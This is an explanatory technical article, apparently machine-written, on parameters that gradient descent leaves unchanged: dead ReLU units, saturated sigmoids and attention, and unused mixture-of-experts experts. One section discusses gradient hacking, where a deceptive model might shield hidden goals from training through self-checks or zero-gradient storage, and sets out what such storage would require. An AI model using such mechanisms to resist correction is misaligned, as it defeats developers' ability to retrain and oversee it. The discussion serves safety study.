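# Dead units, saturated activations and normalization invariances: parameters that gradient descent leaves unchanged

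## Why some parameters do not change in training

A neural network is a function built from simple arithmetic and a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by gradient descent. A program runs the network on example inputs and scores the outputs with a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. For each parameter, the program then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

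A *gradient-shielded parameter* is one whose loss gradient is zero or negligible on the training data, so gradient descent on the loss leaves it effectively unchanged. A rectified unit (ReLU) outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If it outputs zero on every training example, small changes to its weights do not alter the loss. A sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, is nearly flat at both ends, and a unit operating in either flat region barely responds to changes in its weights. When a normalization layer rescales a vector to a standard size, the length of the weight vector that produced it does not affect the layer's output.

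People who train networks mostly regard such parameters as a nuisance, since they take up memory and contribute nothing. Some AI safety researchers worry instead that information could remain in them through training and affect behaviour later. Both concerns arise because gradient descent does not change a parameter when the gradient of the loss with respect to it is zero.

### Gradients and backpropagation

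The gradient of a parameter is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. If raising a weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.02, the gradient is about −2. Measuring every slope this way, by changing one weight at a time and running the network again, would take a million and one runs per training example for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation computes all the slopes with one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as two forward passes (*How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*).

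Take one unit in the middle of a network. It receives activations a₁, a₂ and so on from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a bias b:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

This sum is the pre-activation. The unit applies its activation function σ and sends σ(z) on to the next layer. Now raise w₁ by a tiny amount h. The pre-activation rises by a₁h. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to z, the loss changes by δ × a₁ × h, and dividing by h gives

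gradient of w₁ = a₁ × δ

The gradient of a weight is the product of its input activation a₁, computed in the forward pass, and the error signal δ, computed in the backward pass. If either is zero, the weight does not change. The gradient of the bias is δ alone, so a unit's bias can still change when all its inputs are zero, even though its weights cannot.

The error signal δ for a unit is itself a product. The backward pass multiplies the error signal of each unit above by the weight that leads to it, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by σ′(z), the slope of the activation function at the current pre-activation. Where the activation function is exactly flat, σ′(z) is zero, so δ is zero however large the errors above. Where it is only nearly flat, a large enough error above can make up for the small slope, so a saturated unit (one on a flat stretch of its activation function) tends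 to learn slowly, but not always. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) writes the gradient for a whole layer as the same product of activations and backward signals, and uses it to find weights that can change without altering the network's outputs.

### From gradient to update

The loss for a dataset is the average of the losses on its examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step. With weight decay, the update is

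θ ← θ − ηg − ηλθ

where θ is the parameter, g its gradient on the batch and η the learning rate. The last term is the decay, which shrinks the weight toward zero by the fixed fraction ηλ at every step, whatever g is. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write that fraction as λ alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the form with ηλ and gives 0.1 as a typical λ for large language models.

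AdamW, a common choice for such models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂/(√ŝ + ε) − ηλθ

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced the method in *Adam* without the separate decay term and recommended β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Common implementations then added the decay to g, so weights with large past gradients shrank less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the decay term outside the fraction.

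If g is zero at every step, m and s are zero too, and the loss term in AdamW is zero divided by ε, so only weight decay changes the parameter. The same holds for Muon, a newer method that orthogonalizes the averaged gradient of a whole weight matrix, because orthogonalizing leaves a row of zeros unchanged. These methods cover current practice fairly well. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the pre-training optimizers of prominent language models, and every disclosed optimizer is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

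Under Adam, a small but nonzero gradient can still move a weight at an ordinary pace. Multiplying every g by a constant scales m̂ and √ŝ together, so the step stays the same size. A steady gradient of 0.0001 therefore moves a weight about as fast as a steady gradient of 1, whereas under SGD it would move the weight ten thousand times more slowly. Adam's step starts to shrink only when the gradient is near ε, at about 10⁻⁸. Kingma and Ba show that, with their defaults, the largest possible step occurs when a parameter's gradient has been zero at every step except the current one. That step is a little over three times η. With β₂ = 0.95, the usual value in the recipes that Dereich and colleagues list, it is a little under half of η. In both cases, a parameter whose gradient has long been zero moves at an ordinary pace or faster as soon as its gradient returns.

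### One silent unit, worked through

Consider a network with one input x, one rectified unit and one output:

output = v · ReLU(wx + b), with w = 2, b = −3 and v = 5

Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1. The pre-activation 2x − 3 then runs from −3 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 1. It is never positive, so the unit outputs zero on every training input. A unit in this state is *dead*. Let e be the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. This slope may be large, since the network outputs 0 and the targets may be far from 0. The three gradients are nevertheless

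- for v: e × ReLU(2x − 3) = e × 0 = 0
- for w: e × 5 × ReLU′(2x − 3) × x = e × 5 × 0 × x = 0
- for b: e × 5 × ReLU′(2x − 3) = e × 5 × 0 = 0

The outgoing weight v does not change because the activation it multiplies is zero. The incoming weight w and bias b do not change because the ReLU's slope is zero at the unit's input, so no error signal passes back through it.

At x = 2, the pre-activation is 1, so the unit fires and the network outputs 5. The unit fires on every input above 1.5, where the network computes 10x − 15, and the training data do not constrain that line. Changing v from 5 to −40 leaves the training loss exactly the same but changes the output at x = 2 to −40. With b at −3, w could also take any value up to 3 and the unit would still output zero for inputs between 0 and 1, so the loss is constant over a whole region of parameter settings.

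### Zero on one example, on the training data, or on every input

The implications of a zero gradient depend on which inputs it holds for. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) count the independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter a network's outputs. They take this count on a single input, on a finite batch, or over all possible batches. For one rectified unit with a weight and a bias, the count on a batch is 0 if the unit is inactive on the whole batch, 1 if it is active on exactly one point, and 2 if it is active on two or more distinct points.

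Gradients are routinely zero on a single example. When a rectified unit outputs zero on an input, the derivatives with respect to all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero for that input. The next example may activate the unit, and gradient descent then changes the weights and can overwrite any information stored in them.

A parameter is shielded when its gradient is zero on every training example, not just on average. A well-trained weight also has an average gradient near zero, either because the gradients from different examples cancel or because the network fits every example exactly. But shifting that weight raises the loss and produces a gradient that pushes it back, whereas shifting v in the silent unit changes neither the loss nor v's gradient.

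Some parameters have no effect on the output for any input. When the same unit is deeper in a network and takes x from another rectified unit, x cannot be negative. If w = −2, the pre-activation −2x − 3 is then always negative, so v can take any value without changing the function the network computes. Parameters that each affect the output can also be changed together without affecting it. In the worked example, doubling w and b and halving v leaves the output the same for every x. Every rectified unit in a hidden layer can be rescaled this way, and many networks have further freedom. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports estimates for 5,000 parameter settings of each of several small architectures. At depth 4, the share of settings with no freedom beyond rescaling was 25, 48 and 66 per cent for widths 5, 10 and 15. At depth 6, it was 1, 3 and 5 per cent.

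If a parameter affects no output, the loss gradient does not change the information stored in it, but that information is also useless, at least until another weight changes and the parameter affects the output again. Hidden storage requires a parameter that has zero gradient on all the training data but affects the output for some input outside it. The parameter v in the worked example satisfies both conditions.

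There are reasons, of varying strength, to expect large networks to have many directions in parameter space that leave the loss unchanged. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) proves that, near almost every setting of a ReLU network with one output, parameter space splits into directions that change the function on a given batch and directions that do not. Grigsby and colleagues show that the number of directions that change it is at most the number of outputs times the number of examples. A network with a million parameters, one output and a thousand training examples must therefore have at least 999,000 directions along which small moves leave the training outputs unchanged to first order. The bound does not guarantee any such directions for a language model trained on trillions of words, because the outputs to fit far outnumber the parameters. For large models,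 the argument relies on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of parameter space affects learning. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses this theory to describe gradient descent as tending to settle where many directions leave the loss unchanged, and suggests that even more directions do so on any subset of the data. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method for finding directions that have an effect on some inputs but not on others.

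Many of these directions involve several weights. If two units always have equal activations on the training data, raising an outgoing weight of the first and lowering the matching weight of the second by the same amount does not change the loss, although changing either weight alone can. The combined change could still affect the output on an input where the two activations differ. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that weights free on the training data might affect outputs elsewhere, and reply that weight decay biases training toward zero in those directions.

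### Gradient hacking, and what hidden storage requires

The safety worry is part of a wider idea, *gradient hacking*, in which a network influences, through its behaviour in training, how gradient descent changes it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term mesa-optimization for the case where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Evan Hubinger's later post *Gradient hacking* (2019) considered such a model that pursues a different objective from the one its developers train it on, and hides this. The model could check whether its objective was still intact and fail badly if it was not. Any small change to the objective would then raise the loss, and the gradient would point away from the change. The model would not need to edit its own weights, which Hubinger said in the comments might be "just normal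 hacking".

A check like this resists change by making the loss rise when the parameters change. Parameters could also be shielded if the loss did not depend on their values, because gradient descent would then have no gradient to follow. One commenter on Hubinger's post recalled an experiment that tried to train a digit classifier to misread 3s as 8s, or something similar, with zero gradients on both digits, in the hope that later training on correct labels would not remove the error. The later training fixed it, though the commenter had not tried very hard to make the protection work. In a reply quoted in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Hubinger expected a deceptive model to have basically perfect loss, in which case the loss would not push the model to change. Every error signal would then be close to zero without any silent units, but the loss would still oppose changes that made the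 outputs worse. Whether any of this could happen in practice is disputed. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) and EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* both describe failed attempts to build an example by hand, and the EleutherAI group also found no proof that it is impossible.

Hidden storage requires that information enter the parameters (*write*), survive the rest of training (*hold*), and later affect behaviour (*read*). A zero gradient helps only with holding, because it keeps the loss from changing a silent unit's parameters. Weight decay can still change those parameters, and changes in earlier layers can still alter the unit's inputs. Reading requires an input outside the training data that makes the unit fire, as x = 2 does in the worked example.

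It is harder to explain how training could write a chosen value into v, because gradient descent changes v only when its gradient is not zero. The unit would have to fire on some training examples while v was learned, then stop firing on all of them without v changing. Random initialization can give v a value even if the unit never fires, but that value reflects nothing the network has learned. The network also could not use the value during training, because v multiplies zero on every training input. With the unit in this state, gradient descent on inputs between 0 and 1 could not have set v to 5.

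## Rectified units that never fire

A rectified unit that fires early in training can later output zero on every training example, and this sometimes happens to many units. Researchers understand the causes fairly well in small networks. In large language models, the number of dead units depends heavily on the activation function and on how "dead" is defined.

### Why a unit loses all its gradients at once

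The one-unit example also applies to a real layer, where a unit has many incoming and outgoing weights. These weights and the bias all lose their gradient together, because the ReLU's slope and the unit's output both depend on the sign of the same pre-activation. Gradient descent therefore can't update one of the unit's parameters to restore the gradient of the others.

In a language model, one dead unit can leave thousands of parameters without a gradient. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models in which every hidden unit of a feed-forward block has three vectors of 2,048 weights. The "gate" and "up" vectors each form a weighted sum of the block's input. The unit multiplies the up sum by the ReLU of the gate sum, and the "down" vector carries the product to the block's output. If the gate sum is negative on every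 training input, the ReLU's output and slope are always zero. The gradients for the up and down weights are proportional to the output, and the gradient for the gate weights is proportional to the slope, so all 6,144 weights have zero gradient.

### How units die

Some units are dead before training begins. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, studied the extreme case, in which a whole layer is silent and the network gives the same output for every input. Most initialization schemes draw weights from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. On a given input, each unit then has an even chance of a negative pre-activation, so all N units of a layer are silent with probability (1/2)^N. For a network of L layers, L − 1 of them hidden, the probability of starting dead is therefore at most

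1 − (1 − (1/2)^N)^(L−1)

With ten layers, this bound is 0.9 per cent at width 10, 25 per cent at width 5 and 70 per cent at width 3. In simulations, the probability at width 3 was about 60 per cent. Lu and colleagues prove that the true probability goes to 1 as depth grows at a fixed width, and to 0 as width grows at a fixed depth. Adding one unit to every layer roughly doubles the number of layers a network can have at the same risk.

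If a network is dead at the start of training, gradient descent cannot make its output vary with the input. It can only find the constant output with the lowest loss, which for squared error is the average of the targets. Lu and colleagues trained a ten-layer network of width 2 to reproduce |x|, which two layers of that width can represent exactly. More than 90 per cent of 1,000 runs ended with a constant output. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) later derived new upper and lower bounds and proved them optimal.

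Lu and colleagues note that this danger is negligible for networks in use today, because their layers have hundreds or thousands of units. Width does not prevent individual units from dying, but a wide layer can lose a third of its units and still work.

A unit that starts alive can die in a single update. Take the one-unit network again, this time with w = 2, b = −1 and v = 5, so that the unit fires on inputs above 0.5. Suppose the next training example is x = 1 with a target of 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The pre-activation is 1, the network outputs 5, and the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 5. The gradients are

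- for w: 5 × 5 × 1 = 25
- for b: 5 × 5 = 25
- for v: 5 × 1 = 5

With a learning rate of 0.01, w becomes 1.75 and b becomes −1.25, and the unit still fires on inputs above about 0.71. With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes −0.5 and b becomes −3.5. The pre-activation is negative for every input between 0 and 1, so the unit is dead. Its outgoing weight stays at 4.5, the value it received in training while the unit was still firing.

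Smaller steps can have the same result if they are erratic. Because SGD works from random batches, weights jitter around the path that the full gradient would take. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, describe the edge of a unit's active region as a one-way boundary. A live unit has noisy gradients that can carry it across. A dead unit has no gradient, hence no noise, and nothing carries it back. Their simplest model is a random walk that stops for good when it reaches zero. If the walk starts at distance d from the boundary and the learning rate is η, the probability that the unit is still alive at time t is

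erf(d / √(2ηt))

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. When ηt equals d², the unit has survived with probability 68 per cent. After four times as long the figure is 38 per cent, and after a hundred times as long it is 8 per cent. Raising the learning rate has the same effect in the formula as waiting longer.

This model leaves out any pull from the loss, so it suits units whose output has little to do with the task. Under the model, every such unit eventually dies, but in real networks the number of dead units jumps early in training, fluctuates and then levels off. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues point out that a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, which shrinks the gradients for all units and the noise with them.

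Their best evidence for the one-way boundary comes from a small network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In one run they subtracted the full gradient from each single-example gradient and updated the weights with the remainder, which is the noise of SGD without its signal. About as many units died as under ordinary SGD. Gaussian noise applied to all weights left far fewer units dead, because it also moved the weights of dead units and brought some of them back. When they applied the same Gaussian noise only to live units, dead units accumulated again, so the asymmetry between live and dead units matters more than the amount of noise.

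### What raises the number of deaths

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues then varied the training settings of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They treated each of the network's 3,904 convolutional filters as a unit, and generally counted a unit as dead if its output stayed within 0.01 of zero. A higher learning rate killed more units, and so did a smaller batch with the number of training steps held constant. Both changes make the updates noisier, so the result is consistent with the random walk.

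Penalties on the size of the weights also increased the number of dead units. Smaller weights bring pre-activations closer to zero, which puts units nearer the boundary between firing and not firing. At the same regularization strength, a penalty inside the loss left more units dead than the separate weight decay of AdamW, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest and the weights approach the boundary faster.

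Many more units died under Adam than under SGD with momentum. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suspect that the cause is Adam's division by the running average of squared gradients, because after a unit's gradients have been tiny for a long time, a few noisy ones produce very large steps. They did not test this mechanism separately, although they had done so for the noise. In wider versions of the network, a larger share of units died, though the number of live units still grew.

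The effect of depth differs between kinds of network. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained variants of two popular convolutional designs on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, units in layers without skip connections (paths that carry activations around a layer unchanged) generally fired with probability below one half, and this probability tended to fall from the input layer to the output layer. In language models, the units that never fire are mostly near the input.

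### Counts in language models

The best-known count of dead units comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They examined OPT, a family of Meta language models of a now-dated design, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and plain ReLU feed-forward layers. They ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the models, including encyclopedia articles, computer code, mathematics problems, legal texts and forum posts, and called a unit dead if its output was zero on every token. In the largest model, over 70 per cent of units were dead in some layers of the first half, and the second half had no dead units. Larger models had more dead units than smaller ones. The 350-million-parameter model had none, and it is also the only one that applies normalization after each block instead of before.

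The test cannot distinguish a unit that never fires from one that fires very rarely, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. They put OPT's training data at 180 billion tokens, about 9,000 times their sample. A unit that fires once in every 100 million tokens would probably not fire during the test, but it would fire about 1,800 times over the training set, and its weights would receive a gradient each time.

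Some evidence suggests that many of the silent units are of this kind. Live units in the same early layers often respond to very few tokens, and the 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 units that fire almost exclusively on one word and its variants. Other units fire only at the first few positions of a text. A unit that responds only to a rare string would look dead in a sample without that string. The 70 per cent is therefore an upper estimate of the share of units that received no gradient at the end of training, and nobody knows how much lower the true figure is.

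Newer counts cover other activation functions. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, measured the first, middle and last blocks of several open models on examples from five datasets, covering question answering, commonsense reasoning, film reviews and toxic comments. For OPT they required an output of exactly zero. The other models use GELU or SiLU, smooth curves that resemble the ReLU but are almost never exactly zero, so for these they counted a unit as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. At the models' ordinary 16-bit precision, Singh and Sajjad found these shares:

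| Model | Activation | First block | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The row for Phi-2 looks like the row for OPT, but the fifth of units counted as dead in Phi-2's first block may still have a gradient. Both GELU and SiLU have a slope of one half at zero, so a unit whose pre-activation always stays within 0.1 of zero would count as dead under this threshold while still passing about half of every error signal. The same caution applies to the ResNet results, where Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also saw "dead" units accumulate with activation functions that have no flat region.

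Exact zeros return when developers choose the ReLU for speed. Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, wanted as many zeros as possible because their software can skip the corresponding arithmetic. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a ReLU on the gate and a mild penalty on the size of the activations. Averaged across layers, more than 30 per cent of its units were dead, meaning that they never fired in one training step of about a million tokens. Voita and colleagues used a window 20 times as long, so this test is more likely to count a rarely firing unit as dead. Far more units are inactive on a single token than are dead. The average token activates only 29 of the 5,632 units in a layer, but close to 70 per cent of the units fire at least once in the million tokens.

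In this model, the sparsity and the number of dead units both settled after about 1,000 of 30,000 training steps, and stronger penalties produced more dead units. When Cetin and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then raised it gradually over the next 5,000, they saw almost no dead units, although each token then activated many more units. The penalty apparently kills units mainly before they become useful. It has no effect on a unit that is already dead, because its gradient must pass through the same flat part of the ReLU.

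### Activation functions without an exact dead zone

The leaky ReLU has a small positive slope below zero, where the ReLU is flat. With a slope of 0.05, the dead unit from the previous section (w = 2, b = −3, v = 5) has a pre-activation of −1 and an output of −0.05 at x = 1. The gradient of w is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 times the error, compared with 5 times the error if the unit were firing. The gradient of v is also nonzero, and the unit still learns on these inputs, though slowly.

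GELU and SiLU flatten out gradually as the pre-activation z becomes more negative. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, and GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = −3 the slopes are about −0.012 for GELU and −0.088 for SiLU. At −10 the slope of SiLU is still about −0.0004, while that of GELU is smaller than 10⁻²⁰ in magnitude. Adam largely cancels the scale of a steady gradient, so a SiLU unit at −10 may still move at an ordinary pace, but a GELU unit there is effectively dead. Shielding is therefore still possible with either function, but the pre-activation has to be much further below zero than with ReLU, on every training input.

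SwiGLU combines SiLU with the gate described above. *Prox* (2026) writes the feed-forward block as

FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For a single unit, let u be its up sum and h the output of its SiLU. The gradient of the down weights is proportional to u × h, that of the up weights to h, and that of the gate weights to u times the slope of SiLU. A nearly closed gate (h close to zero) therefore slows the up and down weights directly. The gate weights can go on learning as long as the slope is not too small and u is not zero.

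Most current open-weight models use this design. *Prox* calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated variant and names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted SwiGLU after the gated versions of GELU and SiLU had performed better than ordinary ReLU and GELU layers. So the reason for the switch was accuracy, and the near-disappearance of dead units was a side effect. The gain was small in Cetin and colleagues' comparison at 1.5 billion parameters without any penalty, where SiLU averaged 47.1 per cent accuracy on seven tasks and ReLU 46.4 per cent.

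Some recent models still use activations with an exact dead zone. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU in its feed-forward layers, which outputs the square of a positive input and zero otherwise. *ParGLU* (2026), which combines squared ReLU with SwiGLU, notes that squared ReLU needs no gate and so allows a wider hidden layer for the same number of parameters. The slope of squared ReLU is twice the input on the positive side, so a unit's gradient shrinks as its input approaches zero and is exactly zero for negative inputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses an ordinary ReLU in the component that scores earlier stretches of text to select the ones its attention layers will use. Determining whether a current model can have dead units therefore requires checking that particular model, including the parts outside its feed-forward layers.

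### Experts that the router never selects

Nemotron 3 Nano and DeepSeek-V4 are mixture-of-experts models. Each mixture-of-experts layer has many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In Nemotron 3 Nano, the router in each of these layers chooses six of 128 experts per token, and two shared experts are also active.

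If the router never selects an expert during training, that expert's weights do not affect the loss and so receive no gradient, whatever the activation function. This condition can sustain itself, because the unselected expert does not improve while the others do. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, calls experts that receive no or almost no tokens "dead experts" and treats them as a symptom of problems in training.

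NVIDIA monitored load imbalance using MaxVio, the load on the busiest expert divided by the load it would have if all experts were equally busy. Each token goes to 22 of the 512 experts, so the highest possible value is 512/22, or about 23. In the median layer, MaxVio stayed near 1.2 throughout training. In the first mixture-of-experts layer, it rose from 4.8 to about 12 by 12 trillion tokens, when a single expert was handling roughly half of all tokens. Training became unstable at around 16 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports a correlation between imbalance and instability but does not claim causation. A high MaxVio indicates that other experts are short of tokens, but not how many are dead, because it measures only the busiest expert's load.

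Developers keep the load even in several ways. The older way is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that penalizes uneven use. A newer one adds a bias to each expert's score, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule:

select the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, then bᵢ ← bᵢ + η · sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the router's score for expert i, nᵢ the number of tokens it received, n̄ the average over experts and η a small step size. At every update, the bias of an underused expert rises by η and that of an overused expert falls by η. If η is 0.001 and an underused expert scores 0.1 below an overused one, the bias updates close the gap after 50 updates, as long as the scores sᵢ don't change. The underused expert then receives tokens again, and its gradient is no longer zero. The rule does not use gradients, so it works on experts whose gradient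 is zero. Ordinary training has no such mechanism for rectified units.

DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on this rule but keeps a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, and *DeepSeek-V4* does the same. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 replaces the learned choice of experts with a fixed hash function of the token's identity. An expert in these layers gets a gradient whenever its assigned tokens appear in the training data.

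Even when routing is balanced, a unit inside an expert in a model with squared ReLU can output zero on every token the expert receives. A change in the routing can revive the unit by sending the expert different tokens.

### Revival when earlier layers change

A unit in the first layer of an image classifier takes the training images as input, so training does not change its inputs. If the unit is dead, its weights and bias also receive no gradient from the loss, and its pre-activations stay the same. Weight decay or a change in the data could still alter them.

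A dead unit in a later layer can start firing because the layers before it are still training. Its own weights are fixed, but its inputs change from step to step and can raise its pre-activation above zero. In the one-unit example, the unit fires when x is above 1.5. Suppose x comes from an earlier layer, and training extends its range from [0, 1] to [0, 1.6]. At x = 1.6 the pre-activation is 2 × 1.6 − 3 = 0.2, and the network outputs 5 × 0.2 = 1. The gradients are now 8e for w, 5e for b and 0.2e for v, where e is again the slope of the loss with respect to the output.

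The update depends on the sign of e. If the network's output is too low, w and b rise and the unit becomes active again, but if the output is too high, they fall. With e = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes 1.2 and b becomes −3.5, so the pre-activation for the input 1.6 drops to −1.58 and the unit is dead again after one step. The outgoing weight v only falls from 5 to 4.98. A brief revival can therefore make the unit harder to reactivate than before while barely changing its outgoing weight.

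Measured revival rates differ by optimizer. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, over 99 per cent of the units that died under Adam never revived. Under SGD with momentum, about 75 per cent of the units that had died were still dead when training finished. Units trained with SGD revived mostly when the learning rate dropped, and most of them soon died again. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) is more optimistic, describing dead units as common at individual optimization steps but rarely dead throughout. The two accounts differ mostly because they define dead units differently. The 2021 paper's toy example uses one training example per step, so it provides little evidence about units that are inactive on the whole training set.

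Changes in earlier layers cannot revive a dead unit if its inputs come from other rectified units and its weights and bias are all negative, because its pre-activation is then always negative. At initialization, this has a probability of (1/2)^(N+1) for a unit with N inputs, so it rarely occurs in a wide network, though training can push a unit into the same state. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, distinguish tentative from permanent death and call a network trainable if it has few enough permanently dead units for the task.

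In a language model, the inputs to every feed-forward unit can change during training. Even the first feed-forward block takes its input from token embeddings and an attention layer, and training adjusts both. The inputs to all the silent units that Voita and colleagues found in the early layers of OPT could therefore change until the last step of training.

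## Saturated sigmoids and saturated attention

The gradient through a rectified unit becomes zero as soon as its pre-activation drops below zero. The gradients through sigmoids and the softmax inside attention shrink gradually as they saturate and, in exact arithmetic, never reach zero. How well saturation protects a weight from change therefore depends on factors that hardly matter for a dead unit, such as numerical precision.

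### The slope of a sigmoid

The sigmoid is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its derivative is

σ′(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))²

This is the product of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is σ(z), and e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 1 − σ(z). So

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

| Pre-activation z | Output σ(z) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

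The slope is the same at −z as at z. Beyond about 5, each further unit of pre-activation divides it by roughly 2.7.

The sigmoid's two flat ends affect a unit's outgoing weights differently, because the gradient of those weights is the error from the layer above times the unit's output. At z = 10 the output is almost 1, so the outgoing weights receive almost the full error, while the incoming weights receive less than a ten-thousandth of it. At z = −10 the output and the derivative are both about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the incoming and outgoing weights both barely change, much as they do around a dead rectified unit.

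### Saturation in early deep networks

Small slopes were a serious obstacle when sigmoids were the usual activation function. In the diploma thesis *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) investigated why recurrent networks, which apply the same units at every time step, took so long to learn to use inputs from many steps back. A later article in English, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, sets out the arithmetic. Each step back in time multiplies the error signal by a weight and a slope. The slope is at most 0.25, so any weight below 4 shrinks the signal. With a weight of 2, each step at least halves it, and after ten steps less than a thousandth remains. Much larger weights don't help, because they push the units into saturation, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. One standard algorithm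 learned to bridge a delay of four steps in at best 78 per cent of trials, and a delay of ten steps in none.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, observed saturation in ordinary layered networks trained to recognize triangles, parallelograms and ellipses in small synthetic images. Each layer had a thousand units. In networks with four hidden layers of sigmoids, the outputs of the top hidden layer fell to almost 0 very early in training and began to recover only around epoch 100, and in networks with five hidden layers they never recovered.

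Glorot and Bengio suggest that the output layer initially does better by relying on its biases, because the random lower layers don't yet compute anything useful. Gradient descent then pushes the top hidden layer's outputs toward 0, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The small remaining slope lets the lower layers keep learning slowly, and once their features become useful, the top hidden layer moves out of saturation. Tanh units avoid this problem because tanh is steepest where its output is 0. Their layers still saturated, one after another from the first upward, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why.

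The four-layer network recovers much as dead rectified units do when earlier layers change. Recovery is easier for a saturated sigmoid because its own weights still have a small gradient.

### Why saturated attention shields only some weights

An attention head moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. For the token it is processing, the head scores every available key, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the values:

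s_j = q · k_j / √d

p_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

o = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Here d is the length of the query vector, and a fourth matrix, W_O, carries the output o to the rest of the network. Researchers often call the scores attention logits. The softmax has the derivative

∂p_i/∂s_j = p_i(δ_ij − p_j)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

The softmax of two scores is a sigmoid of the gap between them, so two keys with scores 10 and 0 get weights p₁ = 0.99995 and p₂ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The four derivatives of these weights with respect to the scores are all plus or minus 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the values are single numbers, v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −2, the output is 2.9998. Raising the first score by 0.01 then raises the output by about 0.000002, while raising v₁ by 0.01 raises it by almost 0.01.

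For any number of keys, the gradient of a score has a convenient form, which Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, use in their analysis of attention software. If g is the error signal at the head's output, then

gradient of s_j = p_j × (g · v_j − g · o)

In saturated attention, every key receives either almost no attention or almost all of it. In the first case, p_j is tiny. In the second, the key's value v_j is nearly equal to the output o, so the bracket is tiny.

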